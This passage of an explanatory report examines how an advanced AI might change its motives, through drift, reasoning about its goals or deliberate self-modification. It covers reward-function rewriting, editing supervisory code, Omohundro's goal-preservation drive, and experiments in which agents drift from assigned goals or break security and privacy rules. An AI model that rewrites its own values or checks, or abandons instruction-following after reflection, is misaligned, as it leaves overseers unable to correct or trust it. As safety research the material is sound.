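# Changing its mind or rewriting itself: how an advanced AI might alter its own motives and hardware

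## What an AI can change about itself

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can learn and carry out roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Such a system would have motives, meaning something in it that makes it favour some actions and thoughts over others, and those motives could shift after its developers had finished with it. A change of mind happens when ordinary thinking and learning shift the motives, with no deliberate edit to the underlying machinery. The AI might also set out to alter itself through direct modification, which means rewriting its hardware, its code, the function that scores its successes, or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network and that determine how the network behaves).

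The claim is that an AGI would probably begin with the less intrusive changes. It would reconsider, learn, keep notes and build tools first, and it would need a compelling reason to change its hardware or its learned values, meaning the motives that training and experience had stored in its weights. The claim could be right about the order of the changes but wrong about how strong the reasons must be, or the reverse. An AI might try all the shallow changes first and then rewrite its values for a trivial reason, or it might require a very good reason but find one before it had tried the shallow changes.

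Both parts concern what an AGI would choose to do, since its ability to modify itself is hard to rule out. An agent that is part of the environment it acts on may get the chance to do so. For example, a program that can operate computers can in principle operate the one it runs on. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) argues that it would be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from finding such chances, so it is more robust to build agents that do not want to take them.

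Some researchers expect much less restraint. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) describes any serious AGI design as just a starting point for a system that will revise its goals and whatever governs how it revises itself. The paper says only that the system will "perhaps" rebuild its own code and hardware from time to time.

### Brain-like AGI

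The claim belongs with a line of work on brain-like AGI, also called neuromorphic AGI, which would copy the main functions of the human brain in software or chips. Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly made the safety case for such designs in 2017. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises their argument that people already know a great deal about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate a brain-like system's dangers and plan its training. The claim about self-change also assumes that an AGI would work somewhat as people do. Otherwise, the way people alter themselves is only weak evidence about what it would do.

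Everitt and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, for the view that brain-inspired designs would be less safe. They add that a loose imitation of the brain may lack safeguards that an exact copy would preserve. According to a short entry on LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* page, such a system has neither the faithful human values of a full brain emulation nor the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow. Jilk and colleagues replied that proofs will probably be hard to find for any type of AGI. That may be true, but it doesn't help much with the question of self-change, because an AGI could learn as humans do without having their innate drives, and so could have quite different feelings, or none, about staying as it is.

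*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2018 chapter by Herd, Read and two colleagues, distinguishes goal changes that come about through learning, as when a person learns to like mushrooms, from deliberate "editing", by which an agent makes its goals easier to attain. The researchers use the term "motivation system" for whatever mechanisms in an agent assess how well a possible action would serve its goals. They argue that this system must also rate lines of thought, because even a very fast machine lacks the resources to think about everything. The system would then have to rate a plan for self-rewriting as worth thinking about, and later as worth doing.

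Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed the most detailed account of how a brain-like AGI would acquire its motives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) outlines it for neuroscientists. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which in an adult is far too complex to understand directly, and a steering subsystem (the hypothalamus and brainstem), which supplies innate drives. He proposes working out the drives behind human social and moral intuitions, editing them, and installing them in the machine. On this account, altering either an AGI's initial drives or the values it has since learned could change what it wants.

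Byrnes also doubts that today's large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have motives of this kind. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, a language model nearly always produces an output because a human would have produced it in similar circumstances. A brain-like AGI would produce it as part of an explicit plan, which it wants to carry out because of its present and past rewards. If that contrast is right, "a compelling reason to rewrite itself" has a fairly definite meaning for a brain-like AGI but a less clear one for a language model, which might edit its own files because a character in its position would.

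### Two ways to judge an action

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. A reward function scores what happens, and the learning process strengthens whatever led to a good score. Herd and colleagues describe the mammalian version: part of the brain registers that a need has been met, such as food when hungry, and a release of dopamine makes the actions that led there more likely in similar circumstances. An artificial agent of this type picks the action with the highest predicted value, which is the sum of the rewards it expects to follow, with later rewards counting for less:

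value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward expected at one step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 expected at the third step adds 8.1.

An agent can evaluate an action in two ways. In model-based evaluation, the agent predicts the action's outcome and its current motivation system scores that outcome. In model-free evaluation, the agent relies on what it has learned about how similar situations were associated with reward, without predicting a specific outcome. Model-free evaluation takes far less computation, which is presumably why people seem to use model-based reasoning for only some of their decisions.

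The difference between model-based and model-free evaluation matters a good deal when an agent considers changing itself. Suppose an AI that looks after a forest sees a way to alter its reward function so that it always gives the maximum reward. With model-based evaluation, the AI predicts that the forest will be neglected and rates the plan poorly by its present motives. Goal preservation, an agent's tendency to keep its goals, arises because the agent judges any change to its goals by those same goals. With model-free evaluation, the AI may never consider the forest, and it will rate the plan highly if new and easy sources of reward have worked well before. Herd and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which the agent selects its thoughts by the model-free method, which takes less computation, but must run the full prediction before it acts on anything as serious as a change to its own motivation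 system.

Herd's 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* applies the distinction between habitual, model-free thinking and deliberate, model-based thinking to language models. According to Herd, a model moves from the first to the second when it starts to reason about its goals, and the same shift produces dramatic changes in behaviour in people and animals. An AI could therefore do most of its work from habit and show nothing unusual until it began to reason about the purpose of that work.

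### Six layers, from reasoning to hardware

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts the parts that a self-improving agent can change into four groups: the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools, and the architecture that ties these together. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses nearly the same four, with workflow in place of architecture. Neither paper gives the reward function or the hardware its own group. This report adds those two groups, merges tools with architecture because both are mostly ordinary code, and includes the AI's passing thoughts as the shallowest layer, for a total of six layers. Changing a layer counts as more intrusive when more of the system depends on it.

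The shallowest change an AI can make is to its current reasoning. Partway through a task, it may conclude that it has misread its instructions, or that one of its aims matters less than it had assumed, and act differently from then on. If it has no lasting memory, the conclusion is lost when the session ends, and nobody needs to undo anything. But Herd calls the conclusions that a capable model would reach about its own goals "very hard to predict", partly because nobody properly understands what a language model's goals consist of.

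Memory and written instructions make such conclusions last. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* defines memory as any learning during use that persists beyond a single session, and predicts that agents with memory will accumulate beliefs and behaviours that change what they effectively pursue. When the memory is a text file, this can happen without any change to the weights. People can read the file and delete entries, so this is the easiest lasting change to inspect and reverse. But deleting a bad entry doesn't fully reverse its effects, because an agent that has relied on it for a month will have written other entries based on it. Even a plainly worded note may have unexpected effects when the agent reads it alongside a thousand others.

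The network is surrounded by ordinary code that feeds it text, runs its tools, stores its notes and limits what it may do. Changes to this code can add abilities or reorganise how the system works. Software engineers handle these changes best, since they can test new code before using it and restore the old version exactly. The exception is code that supervises the system, because a small edit to it can leave people unable to notice the next edit.

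*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports an objection from a critic who asked why an AI would modify itself at all when it can make tools and attach external modules without touching its source code. The critic meant this as a reason to doubt that AIs would have any drive to improve themselves. The objection doesn't establish that, because an AI might exhaust what tools can do for it. But it does support the view that an AI can improve a great deal before it has to change its own code.

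A neural network's weights hold nearly everything it has learned, including both its skills and its values. The same weights serve many purposes, so an edit aimed at one habit can disturb others. Someone who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them, but the network then loses everything it has learned since. Another difficulty is that after the edit, the edited system decides whether to go back. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a framework for building AGI, includes a remedy: the system keeps its earlier versions, uses them to evaluate its current self, and now and then rolls back.

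*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) gives a reason to expect trouble as self-edits accumulate. It models a self-modifying agent as moving through a series of hypothesis classes, H₀ → H₁ → …. Each class is roughly the set of patterns the agent can learn, and each edit can enlarge or reshape the next class. The agent learns from a finite supply of human feedback and written rules. An amount of correction that settles how a limited learner will behave in new cases may leave a much more flexible learner with many ways to fit the corrections and still go wrong elsewhere. If nothing restrains the growth of the hypothesis classes, the corrections stop generalising.

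Rewriting the reward function changes what a system learns afterwards. If the system uses the function only during training, nothing changes at first, but its learned values drift towards the new target as training continues. An agent that scores its plans with the function directly would behave differently at once. Restoring the old function may take a few lines of code, but the weights would still contain values learned under the new one. People who design reward functions professionally are bad at predicting their effects. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent, described by Clark and Amodei in 2016, that went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race because its designers had got the reward slightly wrong. An AI that rewrote its own reward function would run the same risk with its own behaviour.

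Everything else an AI might change about itself runs on its hardware. To replace that hardware, an AI needs equipment, power and quite possibly human help, and a botched replacement could destroy the system that would have to repair it. The effect on behaviour may still be easy to predict if the new chips are faster versions of the same kind, since an exact copy of the weights should act much as before, but faster. The effect is harder to predict if the circuits are redesigned to store and update what the system has learned in different ways.

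The order of the layers is therefore a fair guide to how disruptive a change is, a rough guide to how hard it is to reverse, and a poor guide to how predictable it is. A train of thought can end almost anywhere, while a move to new chips may change hardly anything except speed. This weakens any version of the claim that groups hardware and learned values together as off limits. For an AI trying to keep its values, a small edit to its reward function would be a greater threat than a new data centre, and the reasons that could justify one change may not justify the other.

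A designer can also let some parts of an AI change faster than others. *OpenCog Hyperon* sketches a system in which experience may alter even the top-level goals, though usually much more slowly than it alters the rest.

### Where a change of mind ends

Knowing which layer changed is not enough to identify a direct modification, because ordinary learning also changes the weights. An AI that keeps training while it works has slightly different weights after every batch of experience. If it comes to favour something new in this way, it has changed its mind, as the person who took to mushrooms did, even though a deliberate edit would make the same sort of physical change. A modification is direct when the AI chooses to alter its machinery as a means of becoming different.

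An AI can meet that test without editing its weights itself. Suppose it wants to care less about some rule, and for its next round of training it picks a thousand stories in which people who break the rule prosper. The training algorithm changes the weights, but the AI chose the result, so this counts as direct modification even though the AI acts through the training process. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong: an AGI that learns its reward function from data may have an incentive to influence the data so that the function rewards something easier to achieve.

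Training agents on data they generate themselves is already a standard technique, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* lists it among the main directions in which agents now develop. If the developers fixed the procedure and the agent only does its tasks, this is ordinary learning. But an agent that chooses the data to get better at chess is modifying itself directly, even if it isn't trying to change its values. Its values may change anyway. Everitt and colleagues point out that an AGI might accidentally corrupt its reward function while trying to improve itself.

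An AI usually doesn't modify itself directly when it writes notes or uses tools. If it writes "prefer cautious plans" in its memory file, its machinery stays the same, and it can later weigh the advice and reject it. Using a separate program for arithmetic doesn't change the machinery either. But if the AI rewrites the code that decides which notes it will see, or which checks apply to its actions, it has modified itself directly.

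Cases are harder to classify when an AI has mixed motives. An AI that keeps choosing a certain kind of task because such tasks go well will be changed by them, and it may well know this. It is still only learning unless it chose the tasks in order to change itself.

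## How motives change through ordinary learning and reasoning

People learn to like exotic foods, switch political parties and take up stamp collecting, usually without deciding to want anything new. Herd and colleagues attribute this to a motivation system in which new things, and even new ideas, can acquire reward value of their own. For example, people aren't born wanting money, but it predicts food, shelter and much else so reliably that they come to pursue it for its own sake. Some keep pursuing it when they already have more than they can spend.

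What an AI wants could gradually change as it learns from reward, because new things acquire value by association. This is called motivation drift, and it can happen even if nobody edits the reward function and the AI never thinks about its goals.

### Motivation drift

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, shows how value spreads from one thing to another. The agent keeps an estimate of how good each situation is and corrects it after seeing what comes next:

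V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the agent's estimate for situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, r is any reward that arrives in between, and γ is the discount factor from the earlier formula. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent just found and what it expected.

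Suppose a warehouse robot enters an aisle (A), reaches a shelf (B) and then gets a reward of 1 for picking up a parcel. Its estimates start at zero, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and on each pass the robot updates A before B. On the first pass V(A) stays at zero, because the aisle brings no reward and the robot doesn't yet expect anything from the shelf. At the shelf it gets the reward, so V(B) rises to 0 + 0.5(1 − 0) = 0.5. On the second pass the robot expects a reward from the shelf, so V(A) rises to 0 + 0.5(0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225, and V(B) rises to 0.75. On the third pass V(A) becomes 0.225 + 0.5(0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225) = 0.45, and V(B) becomes 0.875. The aisle has never produced a reward, but the robot now values it about half as much as the shelf.

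Then the staff move the parcels to another part of the building, and the trip no longer ends in a reward.

| Pass | Reward | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The aisle's value goes up at first, because the robot updates A from its old, high estimate of B. On the fifth pass, the second without a reward, the robot values the aisle more than it did while the parcels were there.

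In this simple model, the attraction fades because the robot keeps going back and finding nothing, and it fades this fast only because α is so high. With α at 0.01, V(B) would take about 69 unrewarded passes to fall by half, and a robot that stopped visiting the aisle would never correct its estimate. So the rule explains how an attraction can outlast the reason for it, but not why someone would love stamps for forty years. That may require a new reward to replace the old one, as when a collector who began for the money stays for the company. Herd and colleagues assume a stronger effect than the rule produces, in which whatever predicts a reward becomes rewarding itself.

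### Representation drift and the diamond maximiser

Learning about the world could change what an agent's goals mean in practice, even if its designers tried to prevent change by fixing those goals by hand, letting nothing else acquire value, and having the agent judge every plan by model-based evaluation. Herd and colleagues call this representation drift. They give the example of a person who decides that cows count as pets and then thinks cows deserve the same protection as other pets.

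Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, develops the standard example, in which an agent is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, since it consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers in the example know about atoms but not what is inside them. In the agent's model of the world, every carbon atom is a type-6 object with a list of its neighbours. The utility function, which scores each possible history by how much the agent wants it, counts the type-6 objects that have exactly four type-6 neighbours.

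Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Its best model of the world now contains protons, neutrons and electrons instead of type-6 objects. Nobody has changed the utility function, but it no longer refers to anything in the model. It therefore counts no diamonds in any future the agent can imagine and gives every plan the same score.

A person in this position would say that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. A formula might not be enough, because new knowledge also raises questions that the old goal didn't cover. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that cares about diamonds would have to decide whether it counts as carbon, which is partly a question about what to value. Arbital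 compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental parts that people value in one another.

If an agent could only think in terms of indivisible atoms, the simplest explanation it could find for quantum experiments would be that a gigantic computer, made of such atoms, was simulating its surroundings. It might then ignore the world around it and try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. Telling the agent to ask its programmers when in doubt is of limited help, because it also needs a definition of "programmer", which can fail in the same way.

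Nuclear physics should not cause this problem for a language model, because its training text includes what people concluded about carbon. But the problem can arise without new physics. According to Arbital, an agent would probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovered what lies beneath quarks, and the new representation could also leave the old definition with nothing to refer to. For a goal such as human happiness, people have reached no settled answer for the model to learn. Herd and colleagues describe an agent that begins by making people happy in conventional ways but, as its understanding grows, decides that it would do better by forcibly giving them heroin.

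People seem to keep most of their values even when their beliefs change greatly. Herd and colleagues suggest that this happens through the same process that makes people's motives drift. Their example is a Christian who loses their faith but still thinks helping the poor is worthwhile. The person once helped the poor to follow God's word and reach heaven, but by the time they lose that reason, they value helping for its own sake and find a new justification for it. An agent with one fixed goal and no other attachments would have stopped helping once it no longer served that goal.

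Fixed goals stop motivation drift but expose the agent to representation drift, because everything it does depends on how it interprets a few definitions. Associative values resist representation drift because the motive is spread over so many concepts that no single discovery can remove it. But they allow motivation drift, since each of those concepts can gain or lose value with experience. According to Herd and colleagues, trying to block both kinds of drift makes things worse, because the designer couldn't let the machine's own intelligence help interpret the goal and would have to define something like human happiness completely and by hand.

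Herd and colleagues lean towards the human-like design, partly because they think most people, given almost unlimited power, would use it to improve other people's lives. That is a generous assumption, and an AI with associative values might lack the social drives that make it plausible for people. Such an AI would also be more open to motivation hacking, which means deliberately altering its own motivation system to make its goals easier to satisfy. The claim that association protects people's values is a hypothesis, which Herd and colleagues support with examples rather than experiments. Motivation drift does at least take many experiences, so people have a chance to notice it, whereas a reinterpretation can follow from a single discovery.

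### What an AI might conclude about its goals

Neither kind of drift requires an agent to think about what it wants, but Herd's 2025 essay on language models is about an agent that does. Herd imagines a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that can work through long projects about as well as a smart and focused person and remembers some of what it learns. It is helpful and ethical, with no hidden motives. Its training has taught it to check whether each subgoal serves the goal above it, because pointless subgoals waste effort. The user's request is above all the subgoals, but only a sort of label tells the agent to stop checking there. At some point the agent may ask what the request itself is for.

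The agent would have trouble finding an answer, because its goals are as obscure to it as to its developers. It might decide that it follows instructions because it cares about people, and that it could often do more for them by ignoring what they ask. Or it might decide that it had only ever followed instructions out of habit. Herd worries that an AI could fully understand what its developers meant by good behaviour and still conclude that this was never its own main goal.

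Herd points out that an agent can fail to achieve a goal by misunderstanding it, so it has something to gain from such questions. Any goal that exists only as a pattern in a network's weights will be somewhat vague, which gives a careful agent a reason to work out what it means. Herd accepts that an agent also has a reason not to change its goal, since a robot that wants to fetch the coffee won't fetch it if it talks itself into wanting something else. But an agent can still end up with a different goal while trying to serve its original one better.

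A more serious objection is that reasoning about a goal needn't give anyone the power to change it. People can understand why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, without becoming any less thirsty. Training may have made instruction-following just as hard for a language model to reason away. Herd replies that hunger strikers stay hungry but act on a goal they have adopted, and that some die for it. This shows that an adopted goal can override a very deep drive, but not that it often does, and hunger strikers are rare. Herd also concedes that "reinterpreting" is often a better word than "changing" for what the AI would do.

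Developers could try to train the problem away. Training on long tasks already does this to some extent, because an agent that abandons its task to pursue something else fails and gets no reward. But Herd argues that this pressure disappears once the agent stops getting sidetracked in training, so its learned resistance to distraction will be only just strong enough for the situations that training covered. Reasoning can take an agent well outside those situations. Even during a routine job, an agent could ask how its values would apply if it ran the world, a case unlike anything in its training. Developers could instead train the agent never to think about its top-level goals, but they would then be trying to build an excellent general reasoner with a blind spot about itself. An agent with lasting memory might need to get past that blind spot only once.

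An AI might find many philosophical arguments unsettling. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, evolution shaped people's moral beliefs because they aided survival, whether or not they were true, so people should trust those beliefs less. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that such arguments support drastic revisions to human values, and that work on alignment had ignored them. They propose testing AI systems with these arguments, since a system that became misaligned in response would probably be open to other failures too. An AI could fail this test without making any mistake in its reasoning, because philosophers disagree about whether the arguments are sound.

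By September 2025, Herd had found no experiment on what happens when a model reasons at length about its own goals. The best-known anecdote concerned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that in some long conversations claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. Users had often prompted these claims by asking about its nature, and a model that plays along with a suggestion can produce the same words as one that has changed its mind.

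### Stepping back from a task

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism that could lead an agent to question its goals. It starts with the agent noticing that an approach isn't working and going back to a higher-level aim to choose another, as long tasks require. The agent's plans form a stack, which might have "do what the developers want" at the top, then "build the app", then "fix the login page", and "rewrite this function" at the bottom. If no rewrite works, the agent should drop that step and reconsider how to fix the login page.

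The researchers proposed that an agent should step back whenever replanning from any item in the stack, using everything it now knows, would lead it to choose a different next action. Stepping back sooner wastes time working out the same plan again, and stepping back later wastes time on a plan the agent will abandon. More capable agents should therefore come closer to following this rule, although replanning from every level before every action would be too slow.

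The rule also applies to the agent's top-level goal. Suppose the agent would give up "do what the developers want" if it ever examined that aim carefully. Planning afresh from there would then lead to different actions, so under the rule the agent should go back and examine it. The same skill that makes the agent good at long tasks would then lead it to stop behaving well. Its motives would be safe from this only if they were reflectively stable, meaning that the agent would keep them after thinking them over with the power to change them. Lucassen and colleagues note that common training methods, such as learning from human ratings, aren't designed to produce this stability.

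People are a partial counterexample to this argument. They readily give up on a jammed drawer but are slow to notice that a career no longer serves any purpose they care about, and they still get a lot done. If AIs are similar, they could do a lot of valuable work before the problem appeared. The argument also assumes that an AI skilled at reconsidering small steps will be skilled at reconsidering its largest aims, and the human case gives some reason to doubt that.

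Lucassen and colleagues ran three tests on models that are now several generations old. In the first, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had to solve quadratic equations, starting by factoring and switching to the quadratic formula only if necessary. The researchers interrupted each written solution at intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the rule would begin to answer yes just before it switched. GPT-4's answers showed roughly this pattern, but GPT-3.5-turbo's didn't. Different wordings of the question gave noticeably different answers, and the researchers had no good way to choose among them. They also meant to use only equations that can't be factored, but both worked solutions they print are for equations that can be factored.

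The second test was a gambling game with three levers that paid 50, 100 and 150 on average. The models had to learn which lever was best and stick with it. None of the four models chose the best lever reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, and the three versions of GPT-4 had no clear ranking.

The third test was the most relevant to unstable motives. The models compared pairs of cards from the strategy game Dominion, and the researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers card X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Someone with such preferences can lose money by paying for each swap and ending up with the card they started with. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle to GPT-4 and asked whether to keep it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six wordings of the question.

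Lucassen and colleagues concluded, with many cautions, that both risk factors were growing with capability. The card test is weak evidence for this. Agreeing to fix an inconsistent ranking of game cards is very different from giving up a commitment to human instructions, and a model may remove a cycle only because the question hints that it should. The trend with capability also looks doubtful now. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found that even the most capable models they tested had significantly incoherent values, and that coherence didn't appear to come from greater capability. Models were less incoherent when they had time to reason than when reasoning was switched off. That fits the idea that reflection pushes models to resolve inconsistent preferences, but it doesn't show which preferences would remain.

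### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have studied the simpler question of whether an agent keeps to the goal in its instructions over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news stories then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The main drift score was the drop in the share of the budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

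When the goal was stated plainly, all four models drifted from it over 30 rounds of trading. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Nearly all of the drift disappeared when the instructions emphasised that the agent had only one goal and should completely ignore the other.

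Emphasis wasn't enough in another version of the task, where the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the hardest conditions, though, it was a little slow to sell the stocks it already held. The other models also did worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

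Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a filler message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared, so the agents weren't simply losing track of a much earlier instruction. When they instead filled the phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift grew with the number of examples. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations between drift and the number of examples weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

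Newer models drift much less under pressure alone. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-round test with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift in any of them. But when the new models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse over the next 10 rounds. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually identified the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

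All the takeovers used a single transcript from GPT-4o mini, so the exact size of the effect may not mean much. The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest. Nearly every model recovered after taking over there, and Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made the right action easier to see. In the trading test, more explicit instructions helped some models, but GPT-5 mini kept to its goal only when told outright to reinvest the money in its existing stocks.

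Outside pressure and the record of past actions both had an influence in these trading runs. Training is another influence, and it can make agents drift more readily in one direction than another. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, followed by 12 programming tasks. The code included comments with arguments for breaking the rule. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to break a rule that went against security or privacy than one that supported them. In the most extreme case, where the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy, and exported user records without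 making them anonymous after reading comments about lost accuracy.

This is closer to a change of mind than copying an old pattern is, because the agents encountered arguments and acted on them. But the values they acted on were already in the weights before they received the instruction. Some of the comments also looked like official notices, including one from a legal department, effective immediately, so a conscientious engineer might have stopped following the original rule too.

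An agent can also stop following a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. Agents on long tasks regularly replace the older part of their history with a short summary to save space. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After a summary, violations rose to 30% on average, and to 59% for the two worst models. Whether the summary kept the rule explained almost all of the increase. The violation rate was zero when it did and 38% when it didn't. Copying the rules back in unchanged after each summary brought violations down to zero and added about 47 tokens.

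An agent that has forgotten a rule may behave the same as one that has decided to ignore it, but the remedies are different. Pinning a rule doesn't help if the agent has read it and been persuaded not to follow it. Chen also found that violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, but by only 6 for safety rules against things like leaking personal data, which models tend to refuse to do anyway. Learned values are stored in the weights and can't be dropped from a summary, which is one reason to expect them to last longer than instructions.

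None of these experiments measured the kind of motivation drift shown in the temporal-difference example, because the agents' weights never changed. Arike and colleagues say they studied goals given in instructions, not goals learned in training. Models' stated values may be even steadier. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) found that models rewriting their own standing instructions kept the same core of stated values, in one case through 100 rewrites, though this measured wording rather than behaviour. How much an AI's motives would shift if its weights kept changing over months of work is still mostly a matter of theory.

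### Whether a strong value can protect itself

Some alignment researchers think a capable agent that understands how reward shapes it could prevent much of this drift. If one value dominates its planning, they argue, the agent will avoid experiences that would weaken that value, much as a recovering alcoholic stays out of bars. It might also control what it learns from a reward. For example, someone who gets a compliment can dwell on the careful work that earned it, which may strengthen the habit of careful work more than the taste for praise. People can't do this reliably, but an AI with better access to its own learning process might.

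Herd grants that this could protect an agent's most central value against sudden change. It protects less against slow change. Suppose an agent accepts any update that reduces a value's weight by no more than 1%, because it considers so small a loss not worth resisting. After a hundred updates that each reduce the weight by 1%, the value has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original weight. The agent judges each update by the values it has at the time, so it may never meet one that seems worth refusing.

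Herd's other doubt is about agents with several values, where protecting one may mean weakening another. *Value drift threat models* describes an AGI that training has left with a thousand competing desires, one of which happens to match what humans want. That one may not win out, because the desires developed together by doing well in combination on some measure of performance, and nothing about that process favours it over the others. An agent that cares about both human welfare and finishing its projects could take on more and more projects, succeed at them, and after a year care mainly about projects.

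Reasoning could end such a rivalry. An agent with several open-ended goals may notice that they compete for its time, and that future learning could erase any of them. It then has a reason to decide which matter most and to make that decision binding on its future self. Herd compares this change to a liquid becoming solid. An agent that once took on whatever goals people gave it would now have firm beliefs about its priorities and be much harder to shift. For some years Herd hoped this would happen early enough to preserve the goals that developers had chosen. Herd now thinks that unlikely by default, because an agent about to make its goals permanent has good reason to examine them first. When Herd led Claude Opus 4.1 through a long conversation about its goals, the model came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting them, though only after a good deal of prodding.

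## When an agent would leave its own goals alone

Drift can change an agent's goals without the agent deciding to change them. To rewrite its goals on purpose, an agent would first have to want to. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a March 2008 AGI conference, Omohundro (2007) gave a well-known argument that it usually wouldn't. The paper calls goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

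### Omohundro's argument

The argument starts with a system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Some of those actions could change its own software or hardware. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro points out that such changes matter more than most actions because they affect everything the system does afterwards. A better algorithm would permanently improve its performance, but a slight change to its goal could make it behave badly, by its current standards, from then on. The system therefore has good reason to improve itself, but also to study its own workings first and make its goals explicit so that later versions can preserve them.

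Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. A random fault or a malicious arsonist's suggestion might give it the goal of burning them, and it would then work against everything it used to want. An agent could also object to a much milder change. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot would resist having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess.

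The argument is attractive because it seems to apply to almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the preservation of final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, among the proposed cases of instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some aims help achieve a very wide range of others. If it's right, people can predict that an agent will protect its goals without knowing what they are.

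Omohundro expects an AI to protect its goals but readily change its code and hardware, and he thinks it hopeless to try to stop capable systems from improving themselves. He expects a system with no access to its own machine code to treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build another agent to run the improved code, or add a layer of software on top of its own and change that instead.

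An agent that makes its goals explicit in order to protect them might change them in the process. Omohundro accepts that an AI's goals may start out buried in a complicated algorithm, so the AI would have to interpret them before it could write them down. As Herd argued in the essay on language models, an agent that works out what its goal means can end up with a different one. Omohundro also allows for a few unusual cases in which an agent would change its goals deliberately, for example to deter an attacker.

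### A formal model of self-modification

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter stated the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, the agent takes one action at each time step and receives a percept, which is what it observes in response. The history is all its actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history, and a utility function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent cares about the sum of these scores, discounted by a factor of γ per step. This sum can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

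To let the agent modify itself, Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts:

policy modification: aₜ = (wₜ, πₜ₊₁)

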